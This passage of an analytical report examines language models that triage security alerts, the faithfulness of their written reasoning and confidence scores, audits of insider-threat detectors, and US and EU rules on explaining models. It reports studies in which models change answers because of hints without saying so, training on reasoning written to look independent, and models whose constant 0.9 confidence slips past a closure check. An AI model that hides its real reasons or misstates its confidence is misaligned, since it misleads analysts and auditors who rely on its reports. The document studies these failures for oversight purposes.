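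A well-written account can also claim more than its evidence supports. Analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they wanted a connected account of an attack, and the researchers give an example that summarizes three log entries: someone failed to log in as "admin", "admin" then gained full control of the computer, and the computer connected to an outside address. The summary begins with "brute-force access", which means that an attacker guessed passwords until one worked, and it puts the attack in a category for the Windows command line. But the log shows one failed attempt and no successful login, and the command that gave "admin" full control belongs to Unix-type systems. An analyst with the three entries on the screen can notice both mistakes, but a manager can't notice them later if the closing report contains only the summary.

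## Language models that investigate alerts and write out their reasons

Language models now do much of an analyst's work in triaging alerts. They search the logs, decide whether an alert is real and write the closing report. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, describes a managed service in which autonomous functions review and close more than half of all cases. If no person looked at a case, the software's report may be the only account of the decision.

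### How a model investigates an alert

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe a simple system of this kind. It works as follows:

1. A standard query counts the events and alerts in the network logs and lists the most active addresses.
2. A language model receives the alert and this overview. It chooses up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and picks words to search for in other logs.
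3. Ordinary software runs the queries.
4. The model, with new instructions, summarizes the results and adds a confidence between 0 and 1.
5. In a last step, the model receives only this summary and labels the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, again with a confidence. It can also ask for more evidence, which restarts the process once.

The choice of queries depends on a hypothesis about what happened. A model that suspects password guessing, for example, will search for failed logins.

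The researchers ran each of four small models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. With only the alert and the overview, no model identified the attack. With the full process, the models identified it in 81% to 100% of runs. GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time, but it also labeled every harmless case "uncertain", so people would have had to review all of those. The results show that searching the logs helps, but the test used one simple attack and an invented alert, so they don't show how well the system would work in a company.

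In one sample output, the verdict is "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9, mainly because of 286 failed logins to one account from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The attempts therefore came through a program on the same server, and the log entries don't show who was behind them. A program with an outdated password could also produce 286 failed logins. The verdict was apparently right, but an auditor could reasonably ask how the model ruled out an outdated password.

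### Missed attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares five common ways of organizing an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Of the 1,247 test alerts, 225 came from attacks. Every method dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70%.

Many of these mistakes followed empty searches. One method, which chooses each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched the wrong hour or computer. Having the model review its own work made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 decisions and made 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

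*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 4, in a simulated company. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught. Every event the models cited was in the evidence, so their errors came from misjudging real events.

Canale then limited which alerts the model could close by sending those with the highest risk scores straight to analysts. This left only 25 of 127 detected attacks dependent on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, the same arrangement missed four attacks. The safeguard helped by relying less on the model's reasoning.

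### A narrative and a record of evidence

Suppose a finance server sends 40 gigabytes to an outside address at night, and a language model closes the alert with this invented report:

> The transfer matches the server's nightly backup in size. The destination belongs to a cloud provider the company uses, and there is no sign of unauthorized access. Verdict: benign. Confidence: 0.93.

This is a narrative that reads well, and a manager would probably accept it. A record of the same investigation would list each query, when it ran, its result and the inference drawn from it.

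| Time | Query | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:02 | Large transfers from the server, last 30 nights | 29 nights: about 40 GB to address A at 01:00. Last night: 40 GB to address B at 02:14 | The size fits the backup, but the time and address don't |
| 08:03 | Owner of address B | A cloud provider that the company uses | Anyone can rent space there, so this proves little |
| 08:04 | Logins to the server before the transfer | Query failed | None |
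| 08:05 | Approved changes to the server, last 7 days | No records | Nothing on file explains the new address |

The model found no sign of unauthorized access because its query failed. Everything in the narrative is still accurate in a sense, including the claim that there is no such sign. A reader without technical training can see from the record that the query failed and that nobody should have closed the alert yet.

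*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* proposes a system called AIDA. Its software adds each result to a list that no later step can overwrite, and the software distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. One model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it using the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, and a third decides.

In one case, the first model classified seven logins to a mail account within three minutes as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The second found no failed logins or outside addresses, and wrote that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The third correctly closed the alert.

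AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, though it sent a larger share of alerts to analysts than the other methods did (18.4%, compared with 8.5% to 14.0%). The test covered a narrow range of attacks, with two kinds of website scanning accounting for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. In a smaller test, the first model did nearly as well without the other two, so the improvement probably came largely from how the system gathered and recorded evidence. The researchers did not study whether analysts could use the record.

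Language models' written explanations tend to overstate the danger of harmless files. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) assessed reports that language models had written about program files. For harmless files, an average of 35% of the reports claimed more than the evidence supported. This figure is rough because another language model assessed the reports.

### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

A record of evidence shows whether the evidence supports a verdict, but not whether it produced the verdict. To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. If a hint changes 80 of 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of those 80 cases, the rate of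 disclosure is 25%. The other 120 answers are left out because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and justified their answers with plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

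*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some models are much more faithful than the earlier results suggested. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that appealed to a wish to agree with the user.

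Security alerts often come with that kind of hint, such as a colleague's remark that it's "probably the backup again". If the remark changes the model's verdict but the report covers only the logs, a manager will think the colleague and the model reached the same conclusion independently. Young's percentages come from exam questions and don't cover the closed models behind many commercial products, so a company can't use them to estimate how often this happens. But it can run the same test on its own system by submitting old alerts with and without such a remark.

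Training can also cause a model's written reasons to differ from its real ones. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that CrowdStrike trained on alerts labeled by people. When the model got an alert wrong during training, the researchers gave a model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They kept only the texts that seemed like independent analysis and used them as part of the training data.

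The researchers also had to choose between accuracy and readable reasoning. Their software first produced instructions with rigid numerical cutoffs, which reached 87.5% accuracy. They rejected these as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, and chose instructions that reached 72.0% but encouraged fuller reasoning. Further training raised that to 87.7%, which was 0.2 percentage points above the rejected cutoffs on the same validation data. An auditor could have checked the cutoffs more easily.

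### Explanations of insider-threat detectors

Researchers can also look for explanations inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) tested such explanations for models that look for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave.

The detector receives a text describing one employee's day and tries to predict each next piece of it. Angdembay trained it on employees with no recorded misuse, so a day it predicts badly gets a high anomaly score. The main data set simulates a company and includes 70 insiders who act out scripted incidents.

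The audit first examined what the score measures. Each text describes an employee's behavior and includes profile details such as simulated personality traits. A score covering the entire text ranked a misuse day above a normal day of the same employee about 68% of the time, compared with 85% for a score covering only the behavior. This weakness is hard to see in the usual test because over 99% of its comparisons are between different people. Even the behavior score depended on the profile. When Angdembay gave a day another employee's profile, the model predicted the same behavior less well, so a high score partly reflects who the employee is.

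The explanation consists of five features, patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on misuse days than on other employees' days. The choice of features depended heavily on the comparison group. In a second data set with five insiders, using a different group changed much of the selection. The original five features were active on only 14 of the 73 misuse days that Angdembay had set aside for testing, and those 14 days came from two people.

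Angdembay then removed the features and measured how much worse the model predicted behavior. As a control, Angdembay also removed five other features that were often active but had little connection to misuse. On misuse days, removing the selected features increased the prediction error by 4.28 thousandths of a nat (a standard measure of prediction error) more than removing the control features did. But this difference was 4.60 thousandths of a nat smaller on misuse days than on matched normal days. The model used the selected features to predict behavior in general, rather than to recognize misuse.

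The last test concerned a stricter control, a change to the model that resembles the removal as closely as possible but leaves the five features intact. "As closely as possible" requires a way to measure similarity. One standard measure counts a change in every neuron equally, and another counts it relative to the neuron's typical size. Angdembay's main contribution is the tipping radius, an estimate of how far the measure must move before the difference between the removal and the control disappears:

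r* = 2|θ| / ‖c‖₁

θ is the difference in prediction error between the removal and the control. The list c gives how quickly θ changes as each neuron's weight in the measure increases, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the entries in c, ignoring minus signs. If θ is 4 units and ‖c‖₁ is 80, the tipping radius is 0.1. If the two standard measures are 2 apart, the finding would disappear after moving only 5% of the way from one to the other.

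Angdembay ran this test 34 times on seven language models. In 33 runs, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between the standard measures. Moving the measure that far in the least favorable direction removed at least 58% of the difference or reversed it. Random moves of the same size changed the difference by no more than 11% in most runs. An auditor who tried a few random alternatives would therefore conclude that the finding was solid, even though someone who knew the results could choose a measure that made it disappear. Angdembay recommends that auditors choose the measure in advance and publish the tipping radius.

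These results are strongest for general-purpose models reading web text and logs, where 13 of 14 main runs confirmed the effect. For the trained detectors, the difference was often too small to measure. The tipping radius is an approximation and tests only one of the choices behind an explanation. Angdembay did not study whether better audits improve analysts' decisions. He stresses that even a faithful explanation of a score would not show that an employee meant harm.

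### Confidence stated in words

The confidence in a model's report is usually a number that the model writes like any other word. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that states 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a baseline of random guesses with suitably low confidence, and two beat the human tester.

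According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Larger models can at least rank their chances. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures. When a conjecture it went on to resolve was paired with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, though the estimates could still be much too high.

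In security products, a badly calibrated confidence score can disable a safeguard. Canale's system let a model close an alert only if it reported a confidence of 0.9 or more. Some models were trained on examples that all contained the number 0.9, so they wrote 0.9 every time and always passed the check. One of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict.

Software can instead read the probability that the model assigns internally to the word "malicious" or "benign". Khanna and colleagues found that written reasoning makes this probability unreliable too. Once the model has reasoned that an alert is malicious, it is almost certain to write "malicious" as its verdict, even if the reasoning is wrong. They therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimate whether the verdict was correct.

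At a threshold where 98% of the "benign" verdicts were right on one set of alerts, only 90.8% were right on alerts from the following week. A manager who had told the board to expect 2 wrong closures in every 100 would have had about 9.

### The 99.7% agreement figure

In August 2026, the security vendor Stellar Cyber promoted a much more impressive result. Its announcement, published by Help Net Security as *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, covers 138,475 alerts from 124 days of customer trials. The company calls the study independent but doesn't name who conducted it. The data came from reports customers submitted at the end of their trials.

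The remaining 0.3% is about 415 alerts, and the announcement doesn't say what they were. If they were all false alarms, the customers spent at most a few hundred hours on them, given Khanna and colleagues' estimate of about an hour per alert. If they were all attacks that the software dismissed, and 1% of all the alerts (about 1,385) were real attacks, the software would have missed 30% of the attacks. At that attack rate, a program that dismissed every alert would still have agreed with the analysts 99% of the time.

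*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged one set of alerts with 97.1% accuracy but caught only four of the five attacks.

Software can also agree with analysts and still be wrong, because a mistake they both make counts as a success. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study were right 83% of the time, so software that agreed with them in 99.7% of cases would have been right about as often. Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy if the analysts saw the software's verdict first, because automation bias would lead some of them to accept it.

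Stellar Cyber doesn't explain in its announcement how the analysts reached their verdicts. The company says the software closed 64% of the alerts as false positives, and that it does so "before a human ever opens them". A buyer should ask whether anyone judged those alerts independently, and how many of the 415 disagreements turned out to be attacks.

### Evidence that another person can reproduce

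Software maintainers have a simpler way to check persuasive reports. A good vulnerability report includes a working test, such as a short program or file that triggers the flaw. The maintainer runs it on the affected version and sees whether the software fails. It then hardly matters how confident the report sounded or whether a person or a model wrote it.

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have received reports without such evidence. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, complained in January 2024 about AI-written reports that looked professional but described flaws that did not exist. He asked one reporter several questions about a supposed memory error and received confident replies before concluding that there was no error. The problem was the work of disproving claims that the reporters had never checked. In January 2026, the project stopped paying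 rewards for reports, to discourage poorly researched ones. Yet Stenberg also praised researchers whose AI tools had found dozens of real bugs in 2025.

For a security alert, the equivalent of a working test is a saved query and a copy of the logs that nobody can alter. A reviewer can rerun the query and compare the result with the report. Rerunning the language model is a much weaker check because it shows only whether the model is consistent, and a consistent model can repeat its mistakes. In one of Canale's tests, a model judged 169 alerts twice and gave each alert the same verdict both times.

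Reproducible evidence is better at showing that something happened than that nothing did. For example, a test can prove that software has a flaw, but failing to trigger one doesn't prove the software is safe. Most alerts end in a "benign" verdict, which requires showing that nothing harmful happened. AIDA therefore closes an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough.

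Even that rule can fail. In a second set of alerts, AIDA missed one attack because it searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, and all three models accepted the result. Anyone who reran the query could have been misled in the same way, so a reviewer also needs to ask what the system didn't search for. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece from the vendor Exaforce in Help Net Security, suggests asking whether a system pauses or continues when data is missing.

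Written reasoning is still valuable when it isn't faithful, because a reviewer can check a report on an alert as a mathematician checks a proof, without knowing how its author thought of it. In the case of the mail account, the first model's confidence of 0.95 gave nobody anything to dispute, but its written reasons showed that the verdict rested only on the frequency of the logins. Reasons that pass a reviewer's check may be enough for a manager who needs a justification, however the model reached its verdict.

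A reader can check only the reasons that the model wrote down. Suppose a model flags an employee for copying 300 files, and every step in its report is correct. The model may still have flagged the employee partly because of their profile, and might have ignored a colleague with a different profile who did the same. The reader couldn't tell this from the report. To find out, someone would have to run the model again with a different profile and the same 300 files.

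## How US bank supervisors treat models nobody can fully explain

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and which payments look criminal, and government examiners ask them to account for those models. US supervisors have therefore had to decide what a bank should know about a model it can't fully explain. Three agencies issued the current guidance on this question on April 17, 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) and a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering.

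The guidance doesn't mention fraud detection or intrusion detection, so applying it to either kind of score is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for fraud scores, because *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) lists fraud detection among the models that banks manage under this guidance. For intrusion scores, the inference rests only on the agencies' definition of a model.

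### Which scores count as models

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. The 2011 definition was wider because it included mathematical theories and did not require the method to be complex.

EPSS is a model by this definition because it uses statistics to estimate the chance of an attack, and so is a neural network that scores files. CVSS probably isn't, since a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic. Elastic's rule that gives every high-risk sign-in a score of 73 isn't one either, although the Microsoft rating that triggers it may come from a model. The definition therefore leaves out scores that somebody simply assigned, which are some of the hardest to defend. The agencies expect a bank's ordinary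 risk management to cover tools that fall outside the definition.

How closely a bank should examine a model depends largely on the model's materiality, which has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk.

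A fraud score that screens every card payment is clearly material. An intrusion score is harder to place because it has no portfolio, and its purpose may not be one of the two the agencies mention. A bank could rate it immaterial and do little more than list it and watch for changes, but that would be a mistake if the score can take payment servers offline automatically, even if it does so only once a year. The business impact of the decisions a score can trigger is a better measure of its exposure than portfolio size.

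The agencies also warn that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. For example, an analyst who reads an anomaly rank of 98 as a 98% chance of an attack is misusing the model, even if it is working correctly.

### Effective challenge and validation

The agencies consider effective challenge part of sound practice. This means critical review of a model by independent experts who can get it changed. When a bank buys a score, its staff can't rewrite the model, but they can still challenge how the bank uses it by raising the threshold, turning off automatic blocking or recommending that the bank drop the product.

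Validation is the work of checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. It normally happens before the bank first uses the model. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies advise the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Validation has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the model's design, its assumptions and the choice of data.
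- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. A calibration check is one example.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check whether the model still works as conditions change.

On conceptual soundness, the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more useful where evaluating a model's theory isn't practical. Interpretability measures presumably include surrogate trees and Shapley attribution, though the guidance names no methods. Benchmarking lets a bank compare an opaque model with another model without explaining either.

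Both substitutes have weaknesses. Surrogate trees can be misleading, and two detectors may agree because their developers used the same flawed data. The agencies mention shared data as a risk when a bank relies on several models, but they don't extend that warning to benchmarking.

US bank supervisors plainly wrote their advice on monitoring with finance in mind. The changes they list include new products, clients and market conditions, but not opponents who study the model to defeat it. "Data relevance", also on the list, could cover such opponents.

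### How far the guidance binds a bank

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies the guidance to every institution the FDIC supervises.

A bank won't face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Two of the three agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have since redefined that term in an August 27 rule, which PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes as setting a higher bar.

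The 2026 guidance is also less demanding than the 2011 version in ways that affect accountability. In 2011, the Federal Reserve called for banks to review every model at least once a year and keep records that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates. It also expected directors to make sure that model risk was within their tolerance. The 2026 guidance sets no review interval and doesn't mention directors. It recommends "adequate" documentation, so a bank could follow it without producing anything a director could understand.

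The guidance covers AI except for generative AI, which includes the language models that write alert reports, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. Many security products now combine covered and excluded kinds, so the guidance could apply to the classifier that scores an alert but not to the language model that explains and closes it.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies will issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and searches up to December 4, 2026 found no sign of it. The FDIC has issued a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes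 to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request covers patching, incident response and the response to AI threats.

The OCC has partly filled the gap for its own examiners with a framework, published on November 4, for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and fraud detection is among the uses that examiners may look at. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank could use to classify risk. Importantly for security, monitoring could cover rare events that might cause serious harm as well as average performance. But the framework creates no requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that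 it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

Examiners are already asking about security tools in this category. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that US regulators were asking banks whether they used AI agents in cyber defense and whether they could track and audit the agents' decisions.

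### What a bank can learn about a purchased score

The agencies recognize that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or method, and say that the principles still apply. A bank should try to understand the product's design, the data behind it and its performance, and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. The agencies don't say how much understanding is enough, or what a bank should do if the vendor refuses to answer.

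The table applies this advice to a purchased intrusion score. The entries are inferences, since the agencies provide no such list for security tools.

| Part of validation | Questions for the vendor | Tests the bank could run | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | What does the score estimate? Where did the attacks and the harmless data come from? | Add harmless content to known malware and see whether the score falls. Compare the product with a simpler detector. | Whether the model relies on a shortcut that these tests don't reveal |
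| Outcomes analysis | What were the detection and false alarm rates on networks like ours? | Investigate a sample of alerts. Stage attacks and count how many the product catches. | How many real attacks it misses |
| Monitoring | Will you tell us before you change the model? | Score the same set of old cases after each update. | Whether attackers have found a way around it |

The first test would have exposed the weakness in Cylance's product, and the last would reveal a jump like the one in some EPSS scores when version 5 came out. A vendor could also agree by contract to give notice of changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends contract terms on audit rights, cooperation with investigations and changes to AI functions, because vendors may alter their models while the contract stays the same.

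New rules may soon affect how hard banks press vendors. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a proposal that would reserve closer oversight for vendors whose failure has a material likelihood of causing serious harm. A bank might then argue that an intrusion detector needs little oversight because it is unlikely to miss a serious attack. The 2023 guidance stays in effect until the agencies adopt a final version, and they have extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

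### Reliability as a substitute for explanation

The guidance relies heavily on the idea that people can justify using a model they don't fully understand if they have measured how well it works. But it still requires reviewers to examine the model's design, so good results don't replace an explanation.

The philosopher Alex John London defended that idea in a 2019 article on medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that made sense in theory but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing is often a better guide than a plausible account of how something works, and that insisting on explainable models could harm patients if those models are less accurate. But he says people should use an opaque system only for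 the specific tasks it has been tested on.

Fraud scores come close to meeting this condition. If a bank confirms 10,000 frauds in a year and its score flagged 9,000, the detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The count isn't perfect, because some victims never complain and the bank may not learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. But most customers notice missing money, so if criminals change their methods, the bank will probably see the detection rate fall within weeks.

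Intrusions are much rarer. Suppose the same bank knows of five in a year and its detector caught all five. A detector that catches only 55% of attacks would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a detection rate below 99% by the same standard, the bank would need its detector to catch about 300 attacks in a row.

The five attacks are also only the ones the bank knows about. It can easily measure how many alerts are false because it has plenty to investigate, but a missed attack triggers no alert. In the nine-percent alert example, an analyst who checked 1,000 of the day's unflagged events at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the one missed attack.

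The bank could stage 300 attacks of its own, one of the best tests available. The results would show how well the detector handles the methods the testers chose, but next year's attackers will choose their own, possibly after buying the same product and practicing against it. Bacteria can also adapt, by becoming resistant to antibiotics, but doctors notice because their patients don't recover, whereas a successful intruder may stay hidden for months.

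These problems seriously weaken London's argument for intrusion scores, but they don't show that an explanation would work better. The surrogate tree for the Heartbleed detector looked sensible, and the detector then missed all 1,000 new attacks. London could fairly cite that as another plausible theory that failed a test. Explanations are more useful for finding faults when outcomes are scarce. Once an expert sees that a detector relies on the time-to-live counter, the bank can know something is wrong without waiting for a missed attack.

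The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter sensibly advised that when a bank lacked the data to validate a model properly, senior managers should know the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or adding other controls. The milder 2026 guidance says that users benefit from supplementing a model's output with other analysis. For example, a bank could isolate one employee's laptop on the basis of an intrusion score alone, since a false alarm would lose an hour or two of work, but require an analyst to find separate evidence of an attack before anyone shuts down the payment system.

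## European law on scores and the right to an explanation

European Union law gives rights to the people whom models score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people and lets them ask how those decisions work. US supervisors' guidance on how banks manage their models gives people no such rights.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 lets people ask what data an organization holds about them. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the organization makes decisions covered by Article 22.

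The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted these articles in two cases about credit scores. The Court answers national courts' questions about what EU law means, and those courts then decide the disputes. In both cases, one company calculated a score and another acted on it, as often happens in security, though neither case involved a security product.

### When a score is itself a decision

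SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, arose after a lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman identified as OQ and refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions.

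OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took SCHUFA's side. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU held that it is, because the score met all three conditions in Article 22:

- There was a decision. The Court gave this word a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation.
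- The decision was solely automated, because software produced the score from personal data.
- It affected the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. This is nearly the same problem as the accountability gap. The Court therefore made the company that calculates the score answerable too.

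Under the judgment, SCHUFA can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law on scoring provides one.

The Court did not say how strongly a company must rely on a score before the score becomes a decision. It looked at what happened to people with bad scores, which is a sensible test for security tools as well. If a bank employee must approve each account freeze that a fraud score recommends, and approves 98 out of 100, the score may still be the real decision under the Court's reasoning. The bank could not rebut this by showing that the employee also reviews thousands of good scores, because those scores harm nobody. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner said on the day of the judgment that AI systems, like credit agencies, often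 prepare decisions for others.

### What a company must tell the person it scored

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer called CK a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how the company had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

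An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough about her score. The company told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so. CK sued again, and another court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's answer.

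In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to certain automated decisions have a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court derived this right from the purpose of the GDPR. Article 22 lets people contest such decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

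For this reason, a company can't satisfy the Court by handing over an algorithm. A formula with hundreds of numbers might let a mathematician recalculate CK's score, but it would not tell CK what to dispute. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, and it ruled that the complexity of a calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. By contrast, an invented letter like this one would probably meet the standard:

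> Your score was 38 out of 100, and the phone company required 50. We used your age, sex and address. We had no information about unpaid bills. Your address lowered your score by 20 points because many people in that area have missed payments. With your previous address, your score would have been 58.

CK could now correct the address if it was wrong, or object that her neighbors' debts are weak evidence about her. The last sentence of the letter is a counterfactual explanation, an account of how different data would have changed the result. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept this kind of explanation, but didn't make it compulsory. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court summarized the duty as telling people which of their data the company used and how.

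For opaque models, the words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. A surrogate tree or a language model's written reasoning might fail this test. A counterfactual avoids some of the difficulty because the company can run the real model twice and report both results, but it describes only the change that the company chose to test. The Court didn't discuss what happens if no explanation of a model is both short and faithful.

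Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores on the expert's list. The Court also ruled that an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

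### The AI Act and its revised dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules that don't depend on a decision being fully automated. Most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Three articles concern explanations:

- Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the organization using it can interpret its output. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks.
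- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override the system or stop it.
- Article 86 lets a person ask the organization that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

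The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, a date that still appears in many articles. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, now apply from August 2, 2028. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the change took effect on July 27, 2026, and delayed the first deadline by 16 months and the second by 12.

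The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14 but doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The right to an explanation in Article 86 may therefore have formally applied since August 2026. It probably has no practical effect yet, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed.

According to the Parliament and Council, a maker that has sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Security vendors update their models often, so they and their customers will need to know which updates count as significant.

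The table applies both laws to three security decisions. The answers are interpretations, since the two judgments don't deal with such cases.

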